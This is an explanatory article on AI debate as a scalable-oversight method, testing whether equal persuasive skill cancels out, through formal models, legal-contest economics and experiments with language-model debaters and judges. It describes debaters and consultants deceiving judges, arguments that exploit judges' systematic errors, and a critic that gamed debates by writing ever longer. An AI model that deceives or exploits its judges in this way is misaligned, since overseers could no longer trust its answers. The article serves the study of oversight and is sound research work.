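# Does persuasive skill cancel out between equally capable AI debaters?

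## AI debate and the claim that persuasion cancels

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and chooses an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, which means keeping supervision useful once the supervisor can no longer check the work directly.

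An AI system that is good at winning arguments may also win them when it is wrong. A common reassurance is that if two debaters have equal persuasive skill, meaning an equal ability to win the judge's vote whichever answer they defend, their skills should cancel out and the result should depend on whatever advantage comes from arguing for the truth. Whether this holds matters more now than in 2018, because developers have begun to train capable models through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind by having it argue against itself before a weaker judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the training reward.) *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing debaters from exploiting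 the judge as an open challenge.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues started from the observation that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. For some tasks, a person can show the machine what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. Supervision is harder still when an answer has flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism might have a hidden flaw too, so the first system should get a chance to respond. Repeating this exchange produces a debate.

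Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to raise its chance of winning.

The zero-sum reward gives each agent a reason to expose the other's lies. Irving and colleagues admitted that training a very capable AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous, and they considered rewarding both agents whenever both behave honestly. But nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the reward, and two agents rewarded together could settle on consistent lies that neither has a reason to expose.

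The running example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the agents chose to dispute, not a full comparison of the two places.

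Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding the best moves in a game of Go with a limit on its length. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no errors. Persuasive skill can't sway such a judge, so it plays no part in the proof.

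For real judges, the proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. To let people try it, OpenAI put a game online in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and one player has to lie about which animal it shows. The players can say anything and draw boxes on a blank background, but each may reveal only one pixel of the photograph. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small box is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass with a dog playing behind it. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the box. Bob has to make his story fit more and more of the picture, until he runs out of replies and Alice reveals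 the pixel that settles it. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's own summary of the work, reports that the honest player tended to win these informal games.

An automated version used handwritten digits, with an image classifier as judge. The same search program played an honest side and a lying side, which took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When the six pixels came from a debate and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, since it was particularly easy to make the classifier mistake a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9.

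Both of these games force one player to lie. In the full proposal, agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, and Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained agents would both end up honest. In many later experiments, however, researchers assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one so they can measure how much easier it is to win with the correct answer when skill is equal. This difference is the truth advantage, and the cancellation claim is about debates with assigned answers.

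### Consultancy, self-play and cross-play

To find out what an opponent adds, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In their version, the judge could question the consultant, who got twice the space per turn so that the judge had as much to read as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. Later researchers have kept the even split between right and wrong answers but changed other details. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with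 Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) drops the judge's questions, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applies consultancy to claims about COVID-19.

In consultancy, the consultant has no opponent whose persuasive skill could cancel out their own. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

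Self-play means that a model debates, or trains against, a copy of itself. It worked very well for Go and chess, partly because the opponent improves as much as the program does. In debate, self-play also keeps the two sides evenly matched. Irving and colleagues wrote that the method relies on the agents being roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and that the easy way to match them is to run both on the same network weights. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the debaters are usually the same underlying system. Even with shared weights, the debate is uneven if one side speaks first. Irving and colleagues suggested having both agents speak at once, playing every debate twice with the order swapped, or giving one side a handicap like the extra points that the second player gets in Go.

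Cross-play sets different models, or different training checkpoints of one model, against each other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used it to rank debaters by persuasiveness. They ran a tournament in which each pair of models debated the questions twice, swapping sides, and counted how often the judge sided with each model. This method needs no answer key because it counts only the judge's choices. To measure how often the judge reached the truth, they switched to self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other. Self-play tries to hold persuasiveness equal so that researchers can study what else affects the judge's decision.

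### Two advisors and a drug

Vaniver, a writer on the forum LessWrong, stated the cancellation claim in early May 2018, within days of the paper's release, in a post about playing the cat and dog game. Shah (2018) highlighted the post in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*. Vaniver imagined that an AI system has developed a new drug. One AI advisor argues that the drug will help patients, another argues that it will harm them, and human judges decide which is more convincing. Vaniver argued that if the advisors are equally smart, perhaps because they are mirrored systems with different targets, any superhuman persuasiveness should cancel out and leave only the advantage of truthfulness.

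The cancellation argument is attractive because judges don't have to resist rhetoric, or even notice it, as long as both sides use the same amount. But cancellation does not give the truthful side an advantage. If arguing for the truth gave no advantage, a judge hearing two perfectly matched advisors would do no better than chance. If people found a particular falsehood easier to believe than the truth, they would be wrong most of the time even with matched advisors.

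Vaniver's own games raised doubts about how dependable the edge is. In one of them Vaniver, arguing honestly for a cat, recognised the coat as tortoiseshell, a colouring that dogs cannot have, and offered this as strong evidence. A judge who did not know the rule had only Vaniver's confidence to go on, and a liar could be just as confident about an invented rule. The one-pixel reveal lets an opponent expose a lie about the picture, but not a lie about what colours dogs can be. A comment in *AI Safety via Debate*, the LessWrong thread about the paper, describes a related problem that could arise even between identical systems. If Alice runs a calculation that takes a lot of computing power before the debate and Bob does not, Alice is free to lie about the result.

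Disputes about inference also worried Vaniver. The game works when the players disagree about a small fact but agree on what would follow from it. A clever liar can instead accept every pixel and dispute what it means, claiming that the dark patch the honest player calls a nose is chest fur. In the drug case, one advisor might say that the drug lengthens life by clearing out aged cells, and the other that a sudden rise in dying cells will shorten it. No single measurement settles the disagreement, and the judge may need as much expertise as the advisors to follow the reasoning. A liar can also make five arguments when the honest player has the means to disprove only one.

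Debaters may also be unsure what the truth is. In one game at Vaniver's office, the players debated a drawing of an animal that could have been a cat or a dog. One player thought it was a cat and the other a dog, but both believed they had the liar's role, so each argued against their own view. Their disagreement about the drawing was not clear-cut. An AI system may be just as unsure about a drug, in which case neither advisor knows which of them is defending the true answer.

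Vaniver's group, however, thought the honest player had some advantage when everyone could talk quickly. An honest player can point to the eyes, nose and paws at once, while a liar has to check each statement for ways it could backfire. Vaniver wondered whether a tool that gave the liar a doctored photograph, or a similar real one of the other animal, would remove that advantage. It might, which suggests that part of the honest player's advantage in human games comes from how slowly people lie, and a fast AI debater may not have that weakness. Vaniver still became more optimistic about debate, but expected it to play only a small part in making AI systems safe.

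### Five premises behind the claim

The argument in the drug example can be broken down into five assumptions, though none of the 2018 texts lists them. Any one of these assumptions could fail while the others hold.

1. Skill and truth add up separately. Persuasive skill helps a debater by the same amount whether its answer is right or wrong, and being right helps a clumsy debater as much as a brilliant one. This could easily be false. A skilled debater might find decisive evidence that a clumsy one overlooks, or keep up a lie that a clumsy one would drop, and then two matched debaters would leave behind something that still depends on how skilled they both are.

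2. Both debaters have the same skill on the side they are given. Copies of one model share everything they have learned, but they may not be equally good at both jobs. A participant in the LessWrong thread, apparently one of the paper's authors, hoped that using the same model on both sides would equalise abilities. The same comment went on to say that in practice a model will have different abilities for different sides of an argument, so that the benefit is probably not large.

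3. The judge responds to the difference between the two cases. Equal improvements on both sides have to leave the verdict where it was. That fails if the judge simply loses the thread as the debaters get better. Irving and colleagues gave the example of a debate over one line of a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen, and asked whether a person could really judge it.

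4. The truth advantage is positive and nothing else remains. The first half follows if lying really is harder than refuting a lie. The second half is a separate demand, because speaking order can sway a verdict, and so can belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by what they already believe. The digit classifier's weakness for 8s and 9s is the same kind of thing. Two equally skilled debaters do not remove leanings like these, since they come from neither debater's skill.

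5. All of this survives training. A reward for winning keeps changing both debaters, and OpenAI conceded in 2018 that it had no theoretical guarantee of where self-play would end up. Irving and colleagues described one way it could go wrong: both agents learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then lose for a while to whichever of them starts lying again. Kenton and colleagues ran into a different imbalance. One model played both the author of a solution and its critic, and in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at ever greater length, until the researchers imposed a word limit.

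## The difference model: what subtracts and what remains

The cancellation claim appears in the 2018 texts only in words. A small model makes the claim exact and its assumptions explicit. The equations are derived from Vaniver's argument, and the worked numbers are calculated from the equations, not taken from experiments.

Suppose that the judge gives each side a score for how convincing its case is, then picks the side with the higher score. Each score has four parts:

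score = truth term + persuasive skill + side bias + noise

The truth term is what the assigned answer itself contributes. A true answer may be easier to defend because the evidence supports it and its defender never has to keep a false story consistent. Persuasive skill, as before, is the same for either answer. Side bias is any leaning that comes from neither the answer nor the debater's skill, such as a judge's preference for the last speaker. Noise is whatever varies unpredictably between debates, such as an apt example or a paragraph the judge misreads.

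Only the differences between the two scores affect the verdict. Let d be the truthful side's truth term minus the false side's, g the truthful debater's skill minus its opponent's, and b the net side bias towards the truthful side. The truthful side wins whenever d + g + b is larger than the opponent's noise minus its own. If F(x) is the probability that this difference in noise comes out below x, then:

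probability that the truthful side wins = F(d + g + b)

When the debaters are equally skilled, g is zero and the model reduces to F(d + b), which has no term for the pair's skill level. Two novices would therefore lead the judge to the right answer as often as two brilliant advocates. This assumes that d, b and F are the same for both pairs, and most of the model's problems come from that assumption.

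### The Elo curve

To get numbers out of the model, F needs a shape. Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results from differences in skill, supply a convenient one, and Khan and colleagues fitted it to their debaters' win rates:

F(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

A lead of zero gives a 50% chance of winning. Leads of 100, 200 and 400 points give 64%, 76% and 91%. If the truth is worth 200 points and nothing else differs between the sides, the judge is right about three times in four.

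Khan and colleagues also rated each model separately for the debates in which it defended the correct answer and those in which it defended the incorrect one. The gap between these two ratings predicts how often the truthful side wins when the model debates its own copy, so it measures d, together with any side bias the experiment did not remove.

The skill gap is harder to estimate from results. Researchers have two models swap sides and average each model's win rates. Suppose the truth is worth 200 Elo points and one model is 100 points more skilled than the other. The stronger model wins 85% of the debates in which it defends the correct answer and 36% of the others, an average of 60%. That average corresponds to a lead of only about 74 points. Defending the truth was already a large advantage in these debates, so the extra skill changed fewer verdicts than it would have in an even contest.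 An overall rating can therefore understate the skill gap between two debaters.

### A lone consultant's skill

In a consultancy there is no second score to subtract, so the judge has to compare the consultant's score with a fixed threshold and accepts the answer if the score exceeds it.

Suppose the truth advantage is again 200 points, so that a correct answer adds 100 points to the consultant's score and a wrong one subtracts 100, and the judge's decision follows the Elo curve. When the consultant's skill equals the bar, the judge accepts 64% of correct answers and rejects 64% of wrong ones. If the consultant is 400 points more skilled, the judge accepts 95% of correct answers but also 85% of wrong ones, and overall accuracy falls to 55%. After another 400 points, the judge accepts nearly everything and is right 51% of the time. The limit is 50%, because half of the assigned answers are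 correct and the judge no longer rejects any. Khan and colleagues added this end point by hand when they drew trend lines through their consultancy results.

The decline depends on the bar staying fixed. A judge who knew that the consultant had gained 400 points could raise the bar by the same amount and get back to 64%. But a judge rarely knows how persuasive an expert is, especially when the expert is more capable than the judge. In a debate, the opponent's score acts as the bar, so the bar rises with the pair's skill whether or not the judge notices.

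### Side bias and noise

Equal skill does not cancel b. If the truth is worth 100 points but the judge leans 200 points towards the false answer, the truthful side is 100 points behind an equally skilled opponent and wins only 36% of the time. Raising both debaters' skill equally doesn't change this figure.

Researchers can deal with some biases by randomising. If the judge favours the last speaker, a coin toss can decide who speaks last. This makes the debate fair, but it turns the bias into noise, so the result is less accurate than it would be without the bias. Suppose arguing for the truth gives a debater a 200-point advantage, and so does speaking last. The truthful side wins 91% of the debates in which it speaks last and 50% of those in which it speaks first, or about 70% on average. Without the bias, it would win 76%.

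Noise doesn't cancel either. If the two sides' noise is independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, so a second debater doubles the variance and multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.4. But a second debater also lets the judge compare the true case with the false one directly, which doubles the advantage the judge is trying to detect, so the comparison is still worth making. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation 1 on each side and a truth advantage of 1, a judge with the best possible bar is right 69% of the time about a consultant and 76% of the time about a debate.

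Some noise is common to both sides and cancels just as skill does. For example, a judge in a generous mood may raise both scores. If the two sides' noise has correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance on one side.

### When skill changes what the truth is worth

So far d has been constant, because we assumed that skill and truth add separately. Now let d depend on the skill the two matched debaters share. We start with a pair for whom arguing for the truth gives a 100-point advantage, so the judge is right 64% of the time.

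If skill simply adds to truth, a pair 400 points more skilled also leaves the judge at 64%. Accuracy is flat as skill rises.

Skill might instead increase the truth's advantage. Suppose this advantage grows by 25 points for every 100 points of skill the debaters share. The more skilled pair then has a truth advantage of 200 points, and accuracy rises to 76%. This could happen if skilled debaters find decisive evidence that less skilled ones miss, since even an expert arguing the false side can't find a supporting passage that doesn't exist.

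Skill may instead substitute for truth, if a good enough debater can give a false answer the strengths that a true one has naturally, such as a consistent story or a ready reply to each objection. If every 100 points of skill take 25 points off the truth advantage, that advantage falls to zero for the more skilled pair, and the judge is guessing. Beyond that point d is negative, and better debaters win more often with the false answer.

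If persuasive skill simply cancelled out between equally capable debaters, the truth advantage would stay constant as skill increased. Khan and colleagues found that it grew with a model's rating. That was encouraging for debate, but it means that some effect of skill remained after the subtraction and happened to favour the truth. Anyone forecasting the results for much stronger debaters has to explain why the remaining effect would still favour the truth.

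### Equal optimisation pressure

A constant d isn't enough to keep accuracy flat either, because F can change. This can happen with best-of-N, where each side generates N candidate arguments and submits the one a scorer rates highest. Khan and colleagues used up to 16 candidates and a scorer that, like the judge, had not read the story under debate. Both sides use the same N, so neither gains an advantage in skill.

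Assume for now that the scorer agrees perfectly with the judge, that candidates differ only in their noise, and that being right adds one unit to every candidate on the truthful side. Write H(x) for the chance that one candidate's noise falls below x, and h(x) for its density. The best of N candidates falls below x with probability H(x)^N, since all N have to. The truthful side wins if the opponent's best candidate falls below its own best plus d, so:

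accuracy = ∫ N h(x) H(x)^(N−1) H(x + d)^N dx

With d = 1, the answer depends heavily on the kind of noise.

| Noise in each candidate | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 76% | 89% | 95% | 100% |
| Gumbel, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 82% | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is 1/x² | 84% | 64% | 55% | 50% |

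The unit means something slightly different in each row, so the first column is weak evidence about which noise is better. The important result is the direction of change along each row.

The tail of the distribution determines the direction, because with many candidates only the extreme ones reach the judge. To clear a high bar, a candidate for the false answer needs noise above the bar, while a candidate for the true answer needs one unit less. With Gaussian noise and a bar at 2, about 7 true-side candidates clear it for every false-side one. At a bar of 3 the ratio is about 17 to 1, and at 4 it is about 43 to 1. A larger N raises the bar, so the truth's fixed head start matters more.

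With exponential noise, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1 however high the bar is, which is why accuracy settles at 73%. With power-law noise, the ratio shrinks as the bar rises. It is 1.23 to 1 at a bar of 10 and 1.02 to 1 at 100. The best candidates on both sides are then so far out that one unit hardly matters, and the side that happened to draw the bigger outlier wins.

Cancellation is exact for the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws. The best of N Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by a fixed amount that depends only on N. Both sides shift by the same amount, so the distribution of their difference doesn't change. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables also follows the Elo curve. The Elo formula therefore fits naturally with the one row of the table that stays flat, and someone who reasons about debate in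 Elo points may be unintentionally assuming cancellation.

The Gumbel distribution also matters when only one side presents evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies an evaluator who tests a hypothesis on a sample that someone picked as the most favourable of several. Even without an opponent, heavier selection helps the evaluator if the data meet a condition that compares them with the Gumbel distribution, but it can do harm if the tails are thick enough.

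In a debate, a thin tail would mean that arguments for a wrong answer improve little with more searching: the tenth attempt is a bit better than the first, and the hundredth is hardly better than the tenth. A thick tail would mean that a few rare arguments work far better than the rest, perhaps because they exploit a systematic error of the judge. If both debaters search hard enough to find such arguments, being right gives a debater little advantage. Testing with a modest N can't show which tail applies, because an argument that turns up once in a thousand attempts has less than a 2% chance of appearing among 16 candidates, and training can search through many more than that.

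A real scorer also predicts the judge imperfectly. Suppose that, besides the noise the scorer can predict, the judge's reaction adds an equal amount of Gaussian noise on each side that no scorer can predict. Accuracy then starts at 69%, and because selection can't act on the unpredictable noise, it climbs towards a ceiling of 76% instead of 100%. With a thick tail, an imperfect scorer also slows the fall in accuracy, but the limit is still 50%.

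Scholars of law and economics studied a two-sided version of this problem long before AI debate. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that decides by the difference between each party's most favourable piece of evidence with an idealised neutral investigator who averages a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator has no stake in the outcome. They found that neither system is better in general, which is roughly what one would expect from the table.

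### Litigation as a contest

Economists have also modelled lawsuits in a way that closely resembles the score model. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, let success in court depend on the defendant's true degree of fault and on the effort each side puts in. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, write out the formula along with a bias term that other economists have used. With M for the merit of the plaintiff's case (between 0 and 1), x and y for the efforts of plaintiff and defendant, α for how strongly effort affects the result, and σ for the court's bias, it amounts to:

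odds that the plaintiff wins = σ × M/(1 − M) × (x/y)^α

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which log(M/(1 − M)) corresponds to d, α log(x/y) to g, and log σ to b. The curve that converts this sum back into a probability is the Elo curve, up to a change of units. If efforts are equal, x/y is 1, so g is zero whatever the value of α. If there is also no bias, the plaintiff's chance of winning is exactly M.

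Hirshleifer and Osborne would call that justice, which they define as the plaintiff's relative success equaling the defendant's fault. A debate has to meet a stricter standard. If a merit of 0.75 means that the plaintiff's claim is true but only fairly easy to show, equal effort still produces the wrong verdict a quarter of the time.

Designers of AI debates try to make the two sides' efforts equal. In court, efforts can be equal without anyone arranging it, as *Comparing All-Or-Nothing and Proportionate Damages* (De Mot and Miceli, 2014) shows with a similar model. When damages are all-or-nothing and a unit of effort costs both sides the same, each side's best response leads them to put in equal effort, however strong or weak the case. If effort costs the plaintiff twice as much, the two sides still spend equal sums, but the plaintiff gets only half as much effort for the money, and a plaintiff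 whose case has a merit of 0.75 wins only 60% of the time.

De Mot and Miceli point out that these costs may depend on the truth. A document that looks genuine is usually cheaper to produce if it is genuine. In AI debate, the truth advantage can similarly be that honest arguments take less effort to produce. If two copies of a model have the same budget, the honest one may therefore make a stronger case.

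Their model also suggests where the noise comes from. The court starts with a prior belief about the defendant's guilt and updates it on the evidence. The parties don't know this belief and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This uncertainty is enough to produce the smooth curve. If the parties knew the court was unbiased and put in equal effort, the better case would win every time. But certainty about the judge also removes a good case's protection against a slightly better advocate. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) derives this from how a Bayesian audience weighs evidence. When the contestants know the audience's prior belief exactly, a small lead in resources can decide the contest outright.

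Skaperdas and Vaidya assume an audience that takes evidence at face value, without considering who produced it or what they left out. They derive two kinds of contest, one in which the verdict depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources or evidence, and another in which it depends on a difference. So "equal improvement" has no single meaning. If two debaters start out unequal and both double their effort, they keep the same ratio but widen the difference. If they start out equal, both the ratio and the difference stay the same, which is a further argument for using copies of one model.

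Osório and Luppi's own formula differs from the score model by assuming that part of every argument is weak and that the opponent can turn that part to its own use. Let a be the solid fraction of the plaintiff's argument and c the solid fraction of the defendant's, both above one half. In the simplest version, a plaintiff who puts in effort x against the defendant's y wins with probability (ax + (1 − c)y)/(x + y). Equal effort again drops out and leaves (a + 1 − c)/2, which is 65% if a is 0.9 and c is 0.6. With those values, the plaintiff's chances never rise above 90% or fall below 40%, however much effort either side puts in. In the score model, by contrast, a big enough lead in skill beats any truth advantage. Which model is closer to the facts depends on whether a debater's opponent can reliably find the weak part of a bad argument.

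Equally matched parties can bias a court's verdict through what they choose to claim. In *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), each party constructs its own interpretation of the evidence. A more extreme interpretation wins less often but yields more when it wins. Verdicts favour the party with the less likely, more extreme interpretation, though this bias fades as the evidence grows or the court gets better at telling the interpretations apart. A debater who earns the same reward for every win has no such reason to exaggerate.

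### Feature debates

All of these contests include the merits directly in the formula, so anyone who uses them has already assumed that the truth affects the verdict when effort is equal. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, dropped that assumption and asked what two perfect debaters would do.

In a feature debate, a long list of numbers called features describes the world. Each debater proposes a value for a quantity that depends on some of these features. The debaters then take turns revealing features, N each. They can't lie about a feature, since the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on each revealed feature to reach an estimate of the quantity. Each debater scores higher the closer its own answer is to that estimate and the further away its opponent's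 is. Both debaters know everything about the world and play optimally, so the skill gap is zero.

If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the judge reaches the truth. If it depends on even one more feature, the judge is no longer guaranteed to reach the truth. The judge's error can then be as large as possible, and for some questions it averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

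The worst case is a question on which one side has more to prove. Suppose a claim is true only if eleven separate conditions hold, and all of them do. Each debater has ten turns, and the judge considers each condition extremely improbable. The honest debater can demonstrate only ten of the conditions, while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge is still almost sure that the eleventh condition fails, and sides with the false answer.

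For the average case, Kovařík and Carey ask whether the number of switches in the "on" position is odd or even. Until the judge has seen every switch, both answers are equally likely, so both debaters do best by answering "one half", which is always wrong. If the judge expects most switches to be off, each newly revealed "on" switch makes the judge very confident in the opposite answer, and the last speaker wins. This gives a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the correct answer. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

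A dishonest debater can also stall by pointing out an unlikely problem with the honest side's case, knowing that an equally unlikely fact resolves it. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal that fact. If resolving the problem takes several facts, the honest debater needs several turns to answer one, and the dishonest debater can keep doing this until the judge runs out of patience.

Kovařík and Carey get a more favourable result when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently. The judge's belief, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, then moves by a fixed amount for each piece, and optimal debaters present their strongest pieces:

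final log-odds = prior + strongest N pieces for − strongest N pieces against

This is the score model again, with the judge's prior as a source of b and the difference between the two bundles of evidence as d. But d is now the truth's advantage in the evidence presented within N turns, which may differ from its advantage in all the evidence. Suppose the prior is even, ten pieces of evidence of strength 1 support the true answer, and two pieces of strength 3 support the false one. All the evidence gives log-odds of 10 − 6 = 4, or a 98% probability for the truth. With two turns each, the judge hears 2 for the truth and 6 against it, and gives the truth a probability of about 2%. The two sides are even with six turns each, and the truthful side leads with seven.

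## Evidence from matched debaters as their skill rises

Under the difference model, judge accuracy could stay flat, rise or fall as two matched debaters improve. Cancellation predicts that it will stay flat. To find out which happens, researchers have to vary skill while keeping the two sides equal, and rate skill without needing to know the right answers. Khan and colleagues built such an experiment in 2024, and other groups have since copied or adapted it.

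### Two ratings for each debater

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Each question was about a science-fiction story, typically about 5,000 words long, that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A tool marked their quotations as verified if they exactly matched the story.

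Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues averaged each pair's win rates over both ways of assigning the answers. They then fitted an overall Elo rating to these averages, still without an answer key.

The separate ratings for correct and wrong answers do need the key. Write C₁ for debater 1's rating with the correct answer and I₂ for debater 2's rating with the wrong one. Then debater 1 wins with the correct answer with probability F(C₁ − I₂), where F is the Elo curve. If debater 1 faces its own copy, the opponent's rating is I₁:

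judge accuracy in self-play = F(C₁ − I₁)

The gap C₁ − I₁ is the d + b of the difference model.

These formulas use only the differences between ratings. If every debater gained 500 points on both sides, the predicted win rates would stay the same, so a tournament can't measure how persuasive a debater is in absolute terms. Khan and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they used the rating of an unmodified Claude 2.1.

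It also follows from the formulas that two debaters are not enough. Suppose a strong debater and a weak one only ever meet each other. The strong one wins 81% of the debates in which it has the correct answer, which is a lead of 250 points. The weak one wins 57% of the debates in which it has the correct answer, a lead of 50 points. Write S and W for the two debaters. The leads add up to 300, and so do the two truth advantages:

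(C_S − I_W) + (C_W − I_S) = (C_S − I_S) + (C_W − I_W)

But the results don't show how to divide the 300 points between the two debaters. They fit a truth advantage of 200 for the strong debater and 100 for the weak one, which would mean accuracy rises with skill, but they fit the reverse split equally well, which would mean accuracy falls. To settle this, the researchers need to add a third debater that debates both of the others, or run the self-play debates and count how often the correct side wins.

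A 100-point gap under one judge also can't be compared with a 100-point gap under another. When Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same debates, the debaters' ratings covered the widest range under the strongest judge. A less noisy judge would widen the range, because the same difference in quality would decide more of the debates.

### A growing advantage in reading comprehension

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters for the tournament from four language models by varying the number of candidate arguments in best-of-N and by letting some debaters revise their arguments after criticism from another model. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and the difference was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then debated a copy of itself on a separate set of questions, and the judge was right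 more often when the debaters were stronger.

With the most persuasive debaters, model judges reached 76% accuracy, up from 48% when they answered without hearing any arguments. Human judges reached 88%, up from 60%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story itself. On the Elo curve, 76% corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points and 88% to about 350. Since the debaters were equally strong, most of the difference between model and human judges' results probably comes from the judges.

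Khan and colleagues also tested whether human judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker. Their best debater had a rating of 141. They tried two others, rated 79 and −60, on a new batch of questions, and the judges were less accurate with both. Accuracy was about the same for these two debaters, although their ratings were 139 points apart. The ratings came from model judges, and people seem to find different things persuasive than models do.

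The human judges' mistakes suggest why judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. The researchers read the transcript of every debate that a human judge got wrong, and in 67% of them the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it had missed a sentence in the story that clearly proved its answer or disproved the opponent's claim. A better debater finds that sentence, and an equally good opponent usually has nothing comparable to quote.

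In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. With the strongest consultants, it was 78% for human judges and 54% for model judges. As the consultants chose from more candidate arguments, those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selecting among candidates had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

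That may be true, but the result could occur without it. If the judge's standard for accepting an answer stays fixed, as in the earlier example of a lone consultant, even equal gains in skill help wrong answers more, because judges already accept most of the correct ones. The consultancy result is therefore weak evidence that optimisation favours lies as such.

The debate result also calls for caution, because the choice of language model affected the ratings more than anything else. A model that writes more persuasively usually also reads the story better, so the more persuasive debaters owed part of their advantage to being better informed. The cancellation claim is about increases in persuasion alone. Best-of-N comparisons within one model come closer to testing this, and accuracy rose in those too. But GPT-4-Turbo's rating stopped improving after 16 candidates, and the link between skill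 and accuracy was weaker when a model other than the judge chose among the candidates.

Honesty training is another possible explanation for the growing advantage. Some debaters conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues point out that if a model always conceded in that position, the judge would be 100% accurate but the protocol would still be useless. They used tempting wrong answers partly to prevent such concessions. If the stronger models were also more reluctant to lie, part of the advantage came from that reluctance and would disappear with a model willing to deceive.

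### Tasks where accuracy barely moved

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same approach on nine tasks. In three, the judge could not see a source text, as in Khan's experiment. In five "closed" tasks, covering mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The last task combined images and text.

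The five debaters rated were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that picked the best of four arguments. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer. On the hidden-text tasks, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill, and judges were more accurate with stronger debaters. On the closed tasks, there was no clear trend. The debaters' ratings were close together on those tasks, as were judges' accuracies, and the experiment can't show the effect of skill if the debaters hardly differ in it.

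The best-of-four debater is the most direct test of equal optimisation, because both sides get the same number of attempts. Kenton and colleagues found that choosing among four arguments raised the debater's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy, which is what cancellation predicts. However, four attempts is very little optimisation pressure, and the debater picked its own best argument instead of using a copy of the judge to choose, so the chosen arguments may not have been the most persuasive to the judge.

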